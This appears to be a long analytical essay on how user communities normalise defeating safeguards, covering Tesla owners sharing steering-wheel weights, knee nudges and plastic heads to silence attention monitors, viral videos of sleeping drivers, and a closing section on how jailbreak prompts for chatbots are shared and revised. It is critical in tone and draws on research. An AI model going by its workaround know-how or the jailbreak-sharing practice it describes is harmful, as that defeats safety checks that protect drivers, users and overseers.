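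Attackers make a clean record even less informative. If an agent has read 10,000 ordinary web pages without trouble, and the trials were independent, its failure rate on pages like those is at most about 3 in 10,000. But if no attacker wrote any of the pages, the record sets no limit on how often the agent would obey hidden instructions.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the companies that build the most advanced models. It draws four mechanisms from the literature on Challenger and other disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (divided work and reporting lines keep safety information from those who need it) and the erosion of independent oversight. Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning and adapting under difficult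 conditions.

False assurance carries over most easily to user communities. A driver who corrects his car's mistakes may come to see them as routine, much as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a kind of agent failure rated it as less serious than did people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. That fits normalisation, but they may also have learned how to spot and repair the problem. The analogy is weaker for a driver who has never seen a mistake, because NASA's staff continually faced evidence of a problem and still carried on "as if nothing was wrong", in Vaughan's words, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

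Vaughan did not think that a group's shared beliefs were enough to explain the Challenger launch decision. In an extract on Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes* page, she writes that NASA's culture of production and structural secrecy made those beliefs persist. A forum has no launch schedule or chain of command, so no manager can overrule a member who wants to keep watching the road. Members may still want to save time, attract viewers or defend a product they love, but they can ignore these pressures more easily than an engineer can ignore an employer. There is also no reporting line to hide failures from them, although selective posting can have a similar effect, and the manufacturer may hold driving data that no member can see.

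A forum's norms can also shift without anybody changing their mind. If cautious members leave and newcomers arrive who never knew why a safeguard existed, the average opinion becomes more permissive. Vaughan's account, by contrast, is about people who worked together and gradually reinterpreted the same evidence. Dated posts could help researchers tell whether individual members became more permissive or the membership changed. Researchers could also check whether a practice gained acceptance after an update made it safer, which would suggest learning, or merely after more uneventful trips.

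## How driver-assistance owners learn workarounds from one another

Tesla owners have argued for years about how to deal with their cars' attention warnings, and many of the threads are still online. Readers can follow owners from their first complaints to using a workaround almost without thinking. Most of the older threads concern Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 driver assistance, which the company designed for motorways. If its steering-wheel check detected no hands for a while, the car showed a reminder, which owners call a "nag". If the driver ignored it, the car sounded alarms, and eventually slowed down and blocked Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which owners call "Autopilot jail".

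### Reminders with both hands on the wheel

The sensor in the wheel measures turning force, not touch. If a driver with a hand on each side pushes equally in both directions, the forces may cancel out, and the car reacts as if nobody were holding the wheel. In *Strap a weight onto the steering wheel*, a thread on the forum Tesla Motors Club, one member who had learned to always drive with two hands got constant reminders to hold the wheel when doing so, but none when driving with one hand. "So in essence, Tesla is teaching me poor driving habits," the member joked. Another, who drove on flat, straight roads in Florida, sometimes missed the reminder because they were watching the road instead of the display.

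Owners of other makes have the same complaint. In *ACC*, a thread on an electric-car forum, Hyundai drivers described getting reminders while their hands were on the wheel, and worried that the car's crash records would wrongly show an inattentive driver. Kia's *Hands-off warning*, a page of an owner's manual, says that a very light grip can set off the message and that objects attached to the wheel may stop the warning from working properly.

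Parasuraman and Riley blamed such false alarms for much of the disuse of automation, but they do not always lead to a workaround. Torque News describes Hyundai Ioniq 5 owners swapping complaints about attention alerts. One replied that switching off the lane-following feature had silenced them, which meant giving up part of the assistance but did not involve deceiving a sensor. Complaints can also reach the manufacturer. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Is Changing Its 'Hold Steering Wheel' Alerts* (Reisinger, 2018) reports that Musk promised to adjust the alerts after a change Tesla made to Autopilot for safety annoyed users.

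### From a complaint to advice

A 2018 Tesla Motors Club thread, *Only way to use Autopilot now..Pic*, shows nearly every stage of how owners learn workarounds from one another. A software update had made the reminders to hold the wheel more frequent. The owner who posted the picture was tall, had wrist injuries and had bought the car for Autopilot. He had adjusted the seat and steering wheel and tried "every hand holding technique posted on the web". He then copied another member's description of the same problem, added a photograph of a weight strapped to his own wheel, and said he was posting it to help others find "a working solution".

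He insisted that the weight was too light to stop the reminders if he let go of the wheel, and that it helped only with the way he held it. If so, he had corrected a false alarm and was still supervising the car. But a reader could copy the idea and stop supervising, and his explanation appears in neither the title nor the picture.

Other members objected at once. One said that the weight might come loose, and asked what the police would think of it after an accident. He argued that drivers who evaded the reminders were the reason Tesla kept adding more, so publishing the trick would "make it worse for the rest of us". Another warned that Tesla could use the post against its writer after a crash. A third had driven two cars for more than three hours each without any device and counted six reminders in total, though he hinted that he owned a product the regulator had declared unsafe.

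The members also disagreed about what was normal. When one wrote that "the rest of us" were managing fine, another replied that many were but "many others of us" apparently were not. Neither had any figures to support their claim about this descriptive norm. Even a member who was "philosophically opposed" to such tricks would rather use one than risk a repetitive strain injury.

A member who was even taller suggested a better solution, which was to save a different seat and wheel position as a separate setting for Autopilot. The owner with the weight said he would test it. The main objector explained how lightly he held the wheel himself and wished the owner luck. Someone who reads only the first post finds the workaround but misses the legitimate alternative and several reasons not to use the weight.

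### How owners defend weights

In *Strap a weight onto the steering wheel*, critics said that a weight could become a projectile if the airbag inflated, or unbalance the wheel in an emergency. One compared it to rigging a seat belt to look fastened, but added that the person who did that would probably be the only one to die. A defender replied that he had tried a weight, hardly noticed it and was "never nagged for hundreds of miles". A weight stops the reminders whether or not the driver is watching the road, so his experience shows that the device works but not that he was attentive.

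Another member argued that a driver who pays full attention breaks no law, and that people are free to switch off their traction control and take responsibility for the results. The comparison is weak because the manufacturer supplies a switch for traction control, whereas a steering-wheel weight gives a sensor false information. The argument also depends on drivers being able to guarantee their attention in advance, but a monitor is useful mainly when a driver who meant to pay attention has stopped.

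The best argument for a steering-wheel weight is that responding to the reminder has its own risks. In another thread, Raurele wrote that a driver who tugs at the wheel on a bend can accidentally switch off the automatic steering, and said this had happened to a neighbour, whose car was damaged. That is a good reason to want a different kind of monitor, but not to go without one, since a driver who relies on a weight may be even less ready when the steering switches off. A member of the same forum told someone to "buzz off" for suggesting weights, and complained that moderators had moved his post. Even if they moved it because of his tone, they may have made a sound objection harder to find.

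Some owners evidently know the injunctive norm, that others disapprove of workarounds, but post in defense of them anyway. *Tesla steering wheel counterweight argument*, on the forum Techboards, opens with "I know there's a lot of pushback against this" and then defends the counterweight. Its writer had previously owned a BMW whose wheel sensed touch and was much harder to trick.

### From advice to habit

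Rattletrap, another member of Tesla Motors Club, called the reminder "asinine" and less safe than trusting the driver, named a website that sells weights, and reported keeping one in place "at all times". Yet Rattletrap was not using any Autopilot features at the time, because of sudden braking and a low speed limit. The reminder no longer appeared, but the weight was still on the wheel and would be there if Rattletrap switched Autopilot back on. Rattletrap also distrusted the current software, which shows that an owner can keep a workaround without overtrusting the car.

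Once people depend on a workaround, they try to keep it working. In a later thread with posts by El joe and others, members tried to work out whether an update could detect weights. One said that Autopilot had begun switching off without warning after 10 or 20 minutes. Another, with the same version, said they drove 60 to 80 miles a day and almost never had trouble. Someone told a third to compare drives with and without the weight. Cheng and colleagues observed the same collective sensemaking among programmers, but these members were studying the safeguard so they could keep avoiding it.

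The same thread may have put some people off workarounds. One owner had been about to buy a weight after a drive full of reminders, then read that it might not work. Others defended Tesla, saying regulators would force a recall if the company did nothing. Another joked that manufacturers in Shenzhen would have an answer within weeks.

These posts show how owners persuade and help one another, but not how often anyone follows the advice. People who read a thread and do nothing leave no trace, and neither do those who buy a weight and never mention it. Threads about weights also attract people who already want one or strongly object to them. Owners post plain warnings about the cars on the same forums. Fortune (2015) reports that when Autopilot was new, owners described on forums cars that steered towards the edge of the road or otherwise malfunctioned.

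### What owners told interviewers

Interviews can reach people who would not post about their habits. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, held between February and June 2022. The researchers recruited mainly through online communities, including Reddit, Facebook, Discord and Tesla Motors Club. Of the drivers, 82% had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, the test version of what is now FSD, and the rest had only Autopilot. The researchers grouped what the drivers said about their driving and counted how many mentioned each kind of behaviour.

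| Behaviour | Drivers who mentioned it with Autopilot | Drivers who mentioned it with FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with one hand | 63 | 31 |
| Using the system where its maker did not intend | 48 | none counted |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | none counted |
| Driving hands-free for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |
| Letting their mind wander or driving while tired, including sleeping | 15 | none counted |

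The 21 hands-free drivers included people who used weights and people who steered with their knees. Nordhoff and colleagues do not count weight users separately, but they quote three people who describe using one, so there were at least three and probably no more than 21. They do not count sleep separately either, but three of the 15 people in the last row describe nodding off in the quoted passages.

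One driver belonged to both groups. After 17 or 18 hours on the road with a weight on the wheel, this driver briefly nodded off, woke up and decided to take the weight off. Even this habitual user recognized when the workaround was too dangerous, but only after nodding off, because the weight had silenced reminders that might have come earlier. Another participant used no workaround but nodded off with hands resting on the wheel, which was enough to satisfy the sensor, so the safeguard failed. A third was embarrassed to tell people about falling asleep because they reacted with "You did what?"

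Participants behaved very differently with Autopilot than with FSD Beta, even though most had both. Autopilot was steady on motorways, and drivers relaxed as they gained experience. FSD Beta made so many mistakes that one participant took over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Another, who had seen a video of a man using it with his hands in his lap, concluded that the man could not have had the same frightening experiences. People most want a workaround when the system seems to need little supervision, so the figure of two hands-free drivers is weak evidence about later versions of FSD, which need fewer corrections.

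The interviewers asked whether participants had looked for information before first using the systems, and listed possible sources, including forums, YouTube, friends and the driver's manual. But the paper does not report the answers. It shows that members of owner communities used weights and fell asleep, but not whether any of them got the idea from another owner.

The sample also cannot support estimates for Tesla owners in general. Participants were 91% male, and 30% were engineers. Tesla had chosen the first FSD Beta users from groups such as owner-club presidents and YouTubers, and later added drivers with high safety scores. Nordhoff and colleagues expect these users to be more enthusiastic than most owners and perhaps more willing to take risks, though drivers with high safety scores may take fewer risks. Some participants may have hidden bad habits from the interviewer. The researchers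 recruited through online communities, so they had no non-members for comparison.

The smaller interview study *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, published in March 2026, reports where drivers got their information. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. For many of them, other users were the closest available substitute for formal instruction. Eleven named YouTube or X as a source, and the other six fell under "Other/Self". One driver had learned from her husband, who had used FSD for years, and another pointed out that FSD came without an instruction booklet.

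Mukherjee and colleagues class "peer and online community knowledge" among the conditions of FSD use that counteract drivers' vulnerability, rather than those that increase it. One participant said that posts and videos "helped know what to look out for" and affected how closely he watched the car in certain situations. The researchers warn that discouraging this kind of learning could do harm if no official training replaces it. But they also describe dependence on informal learning as a burden that Tesla's lack of guidance places on drivers, and they conclude that a condition that protects a driver in one situation can endanger him in another.

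This is a reasonable reading of what participants said, but the study did not measure whether those who learned from YouTube drove more safely, and one of them said he had fallen asleep on the highway. All 17 participants had used FSD for at least six months and still used it, so the study left out anyone who had quit after a bad experience. Drivers may also be more willing to tell a researcher that a video taught them caution than that it taught them to ignore a warning.

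The paper cites the scholar Stilgoe's point that users' workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. For example, the complaint from the tall owner with sore wrists was evidence for Tesla that its sensor failed for some attentive drivers. If a weight satisfies him and everyone like him, the complaints may stop without Tesla changing the sensor.

### What drivers learn without a forum

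People can also adapt to a safeguard without advice. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to driver-assistance systems as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation. They gave each driver half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, and fitted the cars with cameras that filmed the driver's face and hands.

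The drivers set off 3,858 warnings in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. For about half of the warnings where the video showed their hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. The owners who complain on forums are therefore describing a real fault, although the researchers counted any touch as a hand on the wheel, even if it gave the driver little control.

Over the month, first reminders rose 26%, from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while escalated warnings fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Drivers responded to reminders faster, then took their hands off the wheel again sooner. They had learned how long they could look away or let go before the warnings escalated.

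False reminders became less frequent at the same time. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. As a rough estimate, applying these shares to the rates for first reminders shows that reminders to drivers already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers not touching it rose from about 52 to 189. A newcomer who complains that most reminders are unjustified may therefore be right, but a month later most of the reminders that person gets may be justified.

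Only four drivers received a lockout, the penalty at the end of the sequence, and one of them had 12 of the 16. Video showed the driver's hands in nine of the lockouts, and in eight of those the hands were on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. This lends some support to forum members who say they lost Autopilot while holding the wheel, though the drivers may have let go before the lockout.

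Mueller and colleagues did not control what participants read, so some could have picked up tips online. Practice is a simpler explanation, since the average driver got 276 warnings in a month, enough to learn their timing. Some drivers also stopped the reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee. In *Discuss*, a thread on the website Not a Tesla App, one owner recommended using the leg in a similar way to another who could not stop the reminders. The habit can evidently start through practice or through another owner's advice.

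*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), a companion study, shows that this is not limited to Tesla. Researchers lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with a comparable system for four weeks. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that drivers will do "exactly" what a system trains them to do, even if that is only nudging the wheel every few seconds.

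If individuals adapt this readily by themselves, a community cannot be responsible for all inattention, but it can spread a different kind of workaround. A driver who has learned the timing of the warnings must still respond every few minutes, and the car still catches the occasional lapse, whereas a driver with a weight on the steering wheel may get no warning for hours. Drivers could think of using a weight on their own, but on forums they can also find a picture, a seller, reports on which software versions it works with, and arguments for using it. Nobody has followed drivers for long enough to find out whether those who learn the timing later look for a device.

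### The trade in defeat devices

Companies noticed the demand, and in 2018 a US firm was selling the Autopilot Buddy, advertised as a "nag reduction device". The seller had adopted "nag" from owners, whose word for the reminder makes a safeguard sound like a nuisance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter. In its *CONSUMER ADVISORY*, the agency explained that it regulates these accessories as motor vehicle equipment and that this one's main function was to disable a safety feature.

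Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* reports that the firm maintained the product was "not intended to be a hands-off device" and was for closed tracks only. The top reader comment, with 228 votes, mocked the idea of going to a track day to have the car drive you around. Tesla supported the regulator, and the firm later listed the product as discontinued.

The letter did not end the practice, because owners could buy similar products from other sellers or use ordinary objects instead. The Driven (2021) reports that in 2021 an owner posted a photograph on Twitter of a wrist weight on the steering wheel of a neighbouring Tesla. Other owners replied angrily, and one asked what was wrong with people. Whatever the photographer intended, the post exposed the practice to criticism but also showed other owners how to do it.

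The Driven linked the picture to a test that Consumer Reports had run that spring. On a closed track, the magazine's staff got a Tesla to drive on Autopilot with nobody in the driver's seat. The test showed that the car's checks could not tell an empty seat from an attentive driver. It did not show that owners were leaving the seat empty, and a reader who wanted to try it could have taken the report as proof that it would work.

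Later devices targeted FSD. The Autopian criticised one that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and the people who promoted it. Owners such as Rattletrap were telling one another where to buy, so some sellers no longer had to find customers themselves.

Sellers responded to the cabin camera by offering the plastic heads described earlier as a way around it. WinFuture's *Tesla Full Self-Driving* (2026) links the heads to a stricter software update. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*, which credits the story to Wired, describes heads about the size of a ping-pong ball, including one of the actor Dwayne Johnson. Electrek calls this sequence of monitoring and workarounds an arms race. The celebrity faces make the product look like a joke, which may make people more willing to buy it and show it to friends.

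A plastic head is harder to excuse than a wheel weight, which can correct a false reminder for someone who is holding the wheel and watching the road. Cameras also make mistakes, and Torque News mentions that glasses and low sun can confuse them, so a plastic head could in principle serve an attentive driver. But in the reviews Electrek found, buyers wrote about using their phones, eating and napping.

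No one appears to have published how many weights or plastic heads have been sold, or what share of owners use them. The press reports show that the products exist and that some people buy them. The 21 hands-free drivers in Nordhoff and colleagues' study come from an unrepresentative group, and some had no device. The earlier figure of more than 100,000 cars is for a different product, devices that unlock FSD where it isn't approved.

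Even a sales total would be a poor guide to risk, because it would omit home-made weights and include Rattletrap's, which sat on the wheel of a car with Autopilot switched off. It would be more useful to know how many miles people drive with driver assistance on and a device in place, and how many of those miles they drive without watching the road.

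## How demonstration videos spread, and what companies do with them

When an owner recommends a steering-wheel weight on a forum, he usually has to explain why, and other members can point out what is wrong with it. He can film himself playing a video game in the driver's seat without explaining anything, because viewers can see the car staying in its lane. Many of those viewers may never have driven a Tesla or visited an owners' forum.

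### What a clip leaves out

Besides the sleeping driver described earlier, the clips that Lambert collected in August 2026 show an owner who played a game with a controller all the way to his destination and boasted that he had "beat the eye tracking camera". Another streamed live television on the car's centre screen and called it "easier than you think". A third lay back in a Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, typed on a laptop, and presented this as a tip for getting more work done.

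Each clip is good evidence that a car kept going for as long as the clip lasts, but not of what happened before or after. Tesla's software records a "strike" when it detects that a driver isn't paying attention, and too many strikes suspend FSD for a week. Viewers can't tell whether the man with the controller already had several strikes, how many times he filmed the trip, or whether a passenger was ready to grab the wheel.

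Some videos of sleeping Tesla drivers may be staged. According to CleanTechnica (2019), when a video of an apparently sleeping Tesla driver spread in 2019, some Twitter users insisted that such clips were staged, and CNBC noted that owners had posted prank videos before. A staged clip is not evidence of how drivers behave, but it can convince viewers that owners sleep while their cars drive, and anyone who copies it may really fall asleep.

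Genuine clips of good driving can mislead too. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people use automation, told Vice about a friend who had sent him footage of a Tesla moving over to give a motorcycle more room. Casner was impressed, but his friend inferred that the car must be able to do all sorts of other things. That inference might be reasonable about a considerate human driver, but with a car it shows the lack of resolution that Lee and See described, because one well-handled situation raised the friend's trust in situations the video didn't show.

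### Why the boldest clips travel furthest

Social media feeds tend to rank posts by how likely people are to watch, like or share them, which can make rare behaviour look common. Suppose owners post 10,000 clips of FSD, and 100 of them show a driver sleeping or playing games. If each of those gets 50,000 views and each of the others gets 500, the reckless clips get 5 million views in total and the rest get 4.95 million. Reckless driving then makes up 1% of the clips but about half of the views. This distortion adds to any caused by owners' choices about what to post.

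Attention may also affect what people post next. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and found that people who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Drivers may respond to attention in the same way, and once videos of people letting go of the wheel are familiar, they have a reason to try something riskier. But the comparison is loose, because writing an angry tweet is much safer than filming yourself napping at the wheel on a motorway.

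Creators can also earn money, because YouTube shares advertising income with eligible channels, and a larger audience generally brings in more. Lambert thinks the drivers in his clips want "clout", but he gives no figures for what such a clip earns, and many of the drivers may get only likes.

Videos of failures can spread just as well. In February 2026 Daniel Milligan posted a video with the words "My Tesla tried to drive me into a lake today!", which drew over 1.2 million views, according to Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026). Ranking by engagement seems to favour dramatic videos whether or not they make the car look good, so it can produce too little trust as well as too much.

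### Counting the sleeping drivers

Lambert's account is anecdotal, but NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. These figures come from *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office about his letter to the US transportation secretary.

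Other accounts are less precise. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes the drivers as asleep "or otherwise distracted", while Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, says they were all asleep with FSD on. Viewers often can't tell whether FSD was on. Carscoops points out that a clip filmed on a Californian highway doesn't show whether the car was using FSD or the older Autopilot.

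Nobody can estimate from 43 videos how many drivers sleep at the wheel, because the reporters could find only what somebody had filmed and posted. The 17 videos from 2026 make up 40% of the total, which could mean that more drivers are sleeping, that more people are filming them, or that recent posts are easier to find.

The people who post the clips also have different motives. In August 2025, motorists in slow traffic near Oakland filmed a woman who seemed to be dozing on a pillow at the wheel, according to The Star's *Sleeping at 104.6kph* (2025). She wasn't showing off, so the video doesn't support Lambert's claim that owners now advertise their misuse. A TikTok clip in InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* supports the claim better. The driver naps with his feet on the dashboard, and the caption is "POV: You took the autopilot feature too serious."

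At least some drivers really do sleep. NBC found 13 citations issued to drivers in California, and in November 2026 police in Ottawa fined a driver 490 Canadian dollars after an officer reported seeing closed eyes and no hands on the wheel. One owner admitted to NBC that he naps on FSD trips, and said that "the taboo has fallen away", according to Popa. He was describing a change in an injunctive norm, but he attributed it to better software and didn't mention other people's videos.

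### The FSD Beta YouTubers

Years before these clips, a small group of YouTubers showed the public FSD at length for the first time. Tesla chose the early testers of FSD Beta without taking applications, and they tended to be investors, presidents of owners' clubs and other devoted fans. Vice reports that they signed an agreement not to talk to journalists or give them test rides. In the agreement, Tesla also told them that many people wanted the company to fail, and suggested that they share fewer videos and only those they thought worth sharing.

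Most of the testers posted referral links, which could earn them benefits such as free charging, and popular channels could bring in advertising income. Much of this depended on early access that Tesla could withdraw. Most of those who refused interviews were more afraid of losing this access than of being sued. Ordinary owners wanted access too. When Tesla began scoring their driving to decide who could join, people were tweeting within 48 hours about how they had gamed the score, in some cases by not braking for cyclists.

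In September 2021 one tester, Galileo Russell, filmed five attempts at driving under Seattle's monorail, whose supports stand in the middle of the road. On one attempt the car swerved towards pedestrians on a crossing, and Russell had to brake and take the wheel. Taylor Ogan, a hedge fund owner who said he also had a Tesla with FSD, posted a clip of that attempt on Twitter, where it went viral. Russell demanded that Ogan delete the clip because Ogan hadn't credited him, and said he would contact Ogan's employer. Twitter removed the clip.

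Russell then deleted his own video. He explained that he had wanted to show all five attempts, "not only the good stuff", but that Tesla didn't want testers to share everything and he would be more selective from then on. His video had been better evidence than most demonstrations because it showed every attempt, including the failure that embarrassed Tesla.

The testers had a reasonable case for their work. One told Vice anonymously that the videos could show "exactly how bad the technology can be and how good it can be". Tesla published no data on how FSD Beta performed, and David Zipper, a Harvard fellow who criticised the system, called the videos one of the best pieces of evidence of its dangers. Consumer Reports wrote in *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* that owners' videos of a new version had worried its safety experts before they received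 the software themselves.

The testers seemed to Vice to be alert drivers who kept their hands near the wheel and stepped in quickly, so their videos could teach viewers that FSD needed constant supervision. The testers complained that clips of failures lacked context. They said the software was improving so fast that a clip of an old mistake might put people off for good. That complaint is fair, but videos of old successes also become outdated.

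### What Tesla did with owners' videos

Tesla has used customers' accounts to defend its software. In August 2022 its lawyers demanded that the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against FSD, take down a critical video. In their letter, they supported the company's safety claims by citing "experiences shared by our customers", according to Fortune (2022). But Tesla had encouraged its early testers to be selective about which experiences they shared.

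Tesla also reposts owners' videos and stories on its own X account. It began a free trial of FSD on April 1, 2024, and the regulator, NHTSA, asked for a briefing. At a meeting on April 15, Tesla described the warnings in its manual, on the car's screen and in a YouTube video. A month later Gregory Magno, a division chief at NHTSA, emailed Tesla about seven posts that he believed conflicted with those warnings. The email is attached to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

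| Date of Tesla's post | What the owner had shown or described | Views of Tesla's post |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Crossing a car park among pedestrians, hands off the wheel | 87,300 |
| April 4 | A U-turn with hands off the wheel, which the driver likened to a robotaxi | 76,600 |
| April 11 | Using FSD to reach an emergency room during a heart attack | 1.6 million |
| April 18 | How FSD could help ageing drivers who were losing confidence | 830,000 |
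| April 26 | A driver who hadn't noticed why the car was waiting at a green light | 16 million |
| May 6 | A 50-minute drive home from a sporting event | 4.8 million |
| May 7 | Hands off the wheel except to answer a reminder | 50.3 million |

According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Was Told to Temper Robotaxi Fervor Months Before US Probe*, every post showed disengaged drivers, but Magno's descriptions are more varied. For example, he objected to the May 6 post partly because users had commented on the original video that FSD would help drinkers get home safely. AFP's *'Idiots will be idiots'* describes a TikTok video of such a trip, with a Tesla as the "designated driver". The heart attack post conflicts most clearly with the manual, because a driver having a heart attack may be unable to take over.

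Magno worried more broadly that viewers would come to see FSD as a chauffeur or robotaxi. NHTSA had already raised the heart attack post at the April 15 meeting. Four of the seven posts, including the three with the most views, came after that meeting.

The YouTube video, which showed a driver with his hands close to the wheel, had 212,500 views. The May 7 post had about 237 times as many. The true gap is probably smaller, since X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, while YouTube counts people who play the video. FSD users also see warnings in the car, but the free trial had just introduced the system to many new drivers, and the route planner experiments suggest that other people's opinions affect reliance most when users have little other information.

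Magno also criticised Tesla's website. Its chat assistant told visitors that FSD was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", and one of its videos opened with a statement that this person was "only there for legal reasons". He asked Tesla to "revisit its communications" and make them consistent with its instructions to users, but acknowledged that Tesla could communicate with the public as it saw fit.

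In 2025 Canada's advertising self-regulator, Ad Standards, was divided over a Tesla video compiled from owners' clips. One owner made espresso in the driver's seat, another danced with her hands in the air, and a third said that FSD had relieved his driving anxiety. A disclaimer telling drivers to pay attention stayed on screen throughout the espresso scene. According to Ad Standards' *Case Number #548* (2025), a minority of its council thought the drivers still seemed to be in control, but the majority found that the video encouraged unsafe behaviour. Tesla did not respond.

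### Drowsy drivers and fewer reminders

In the May 7 post, Tesla claimed that FSD could help reduce fatigue. In September 2025, a hacker known as greentheonly found new alerts in the car's software that made a similar suggestion. One read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," according to CleanTechnica (2025). Another invited drivers who had drifted in their lane to let FSD assist them.

Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla how it reconciled such a feature with manuals that require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. She was concerned that it would encourage overreliance and promote FSD to people who might be unable to supervise it. She also asked whether the feature was connected to two public statements from August 2025, that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that drivers would get fewer "nags".

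One argument for the drowsiness message is that a tired driver who is going to carry on anyway may be safer with FSD than without it. But the message could also persuade people to keep driving when they would otherwise have stopped. Suppose a share k of the drivers who follow the message would otherwise have stopped, and FSD multiplies a drowsy driver's crash risk by m. The message then increases the total risk if m is greater than 1 − k. If FSD halves the risk, the message increases the total once more than half of those who follow it would have stopped. Neither k nor m appears to be public.

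Topka wanted an answer by September 30, 2025, but Tesla does not appear to have published one. A separate Tesla reply, about its robotaxis, is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) also asked the agency to withhold marked parts of the company's response to the letter that contained Magno's email.

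Tesla went further in the direction that worried the regulator. In 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted software that made it easier to text at the wheel, but he conceded that doing so was "illegal in most states", according to Lambert. Fortune (2025) reports that it is illegal in every state except Montana.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its FSD investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*). But the analysis concerns how FSD performs in poor visibility, so even a recall might not affect Tesla's posts. When Krishnamoorthi raised the drowsiness message with the transportation secretary that September, neither Tesla nor NHTSA immediately commented (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping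 Tesla drivers*). By late November neither seems to have announced any change to Tesla's messages in response.

### Autonowashing

In 2020 the researcher Liza Dixon coined the word "autonowashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It means making unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. A company can autonowash with genuine footage of a car driving perfectly if it leads viewers to think that nobody has to watch the road.

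Owners' clips can create the same false impression without the company making any claim. Lambert argues that Tesla benefits from leaving such clips alone because they promote FSD and can later serve as evidence that a driver who crashed was misusing it. His account of Tesla's incentives is plausible, but he offers no evidence that this is a deliberate strategy.

There is some experimental evidence that promotion changes what people believe about Level 2 systems. In a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, Singer and Jenness introduced 90 drivers to the same driver-assistance system under one of two invented names. One group heard about "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on what it could do, and the other about "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility. The "AutonoDrive" group tended to overestimate what the system could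 do.

The study did not test owners' clips. These might have a weaker effect because viewers can dismiss a stranger as foolish, or a stronger one because the owner isn't obviously selling anything. Viewers' own experience matters too, since the FSD Beta driver mentioned earlier was unconvinced by a video of hands-free driving. To measure the effect of such a clip, researchers could show it to some new users, show others the same drive with an attentive driver, and compare how long each group looks away from the road in a simulator.

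## How jailbreak-sharing communities work

A jailbreak is only text, so anyone who finds one online can paste it into a chatbot and see within seconds whether it works. This makes it easier for members of jailbreak forums to check each other's advice than for Tesla owners, who need the right car and perhaps a plastic head to copy a trick from a video. Trying a jailbreak is also usually less risky for the person doing it. But forum members mostly check whether the chatbot answers, not whether its answer is right.

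### From a single post to a collection

Typically, somebody posts a prompt on a forum or chat server, and other members try it and report whether it works. When the developer changes the model and the prompt stops working, someone may post a revised version. Websites then collect the prompts, making them available to people who could not have written them.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed this process through its first year. They gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, mostly from Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Users of these platforms had labelled 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

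Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Just 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and they shared about nine each. The busiest, on Discord, posted 36 in 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models. Together, these 28 regulars would have shared about 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the total, while the people who posted only once could have supplied up to 45%. The regulars may still have had disproportionate influence if other people copied their prompts.

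Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small families, over 42 days. Larger families involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. The researchers suggest that people spread and revise the prompts that work and drop the rest. That is plausible, but the difference in lifespan is weak evidence for it, because a family with more prompts will tend to cover a longer period anyway.

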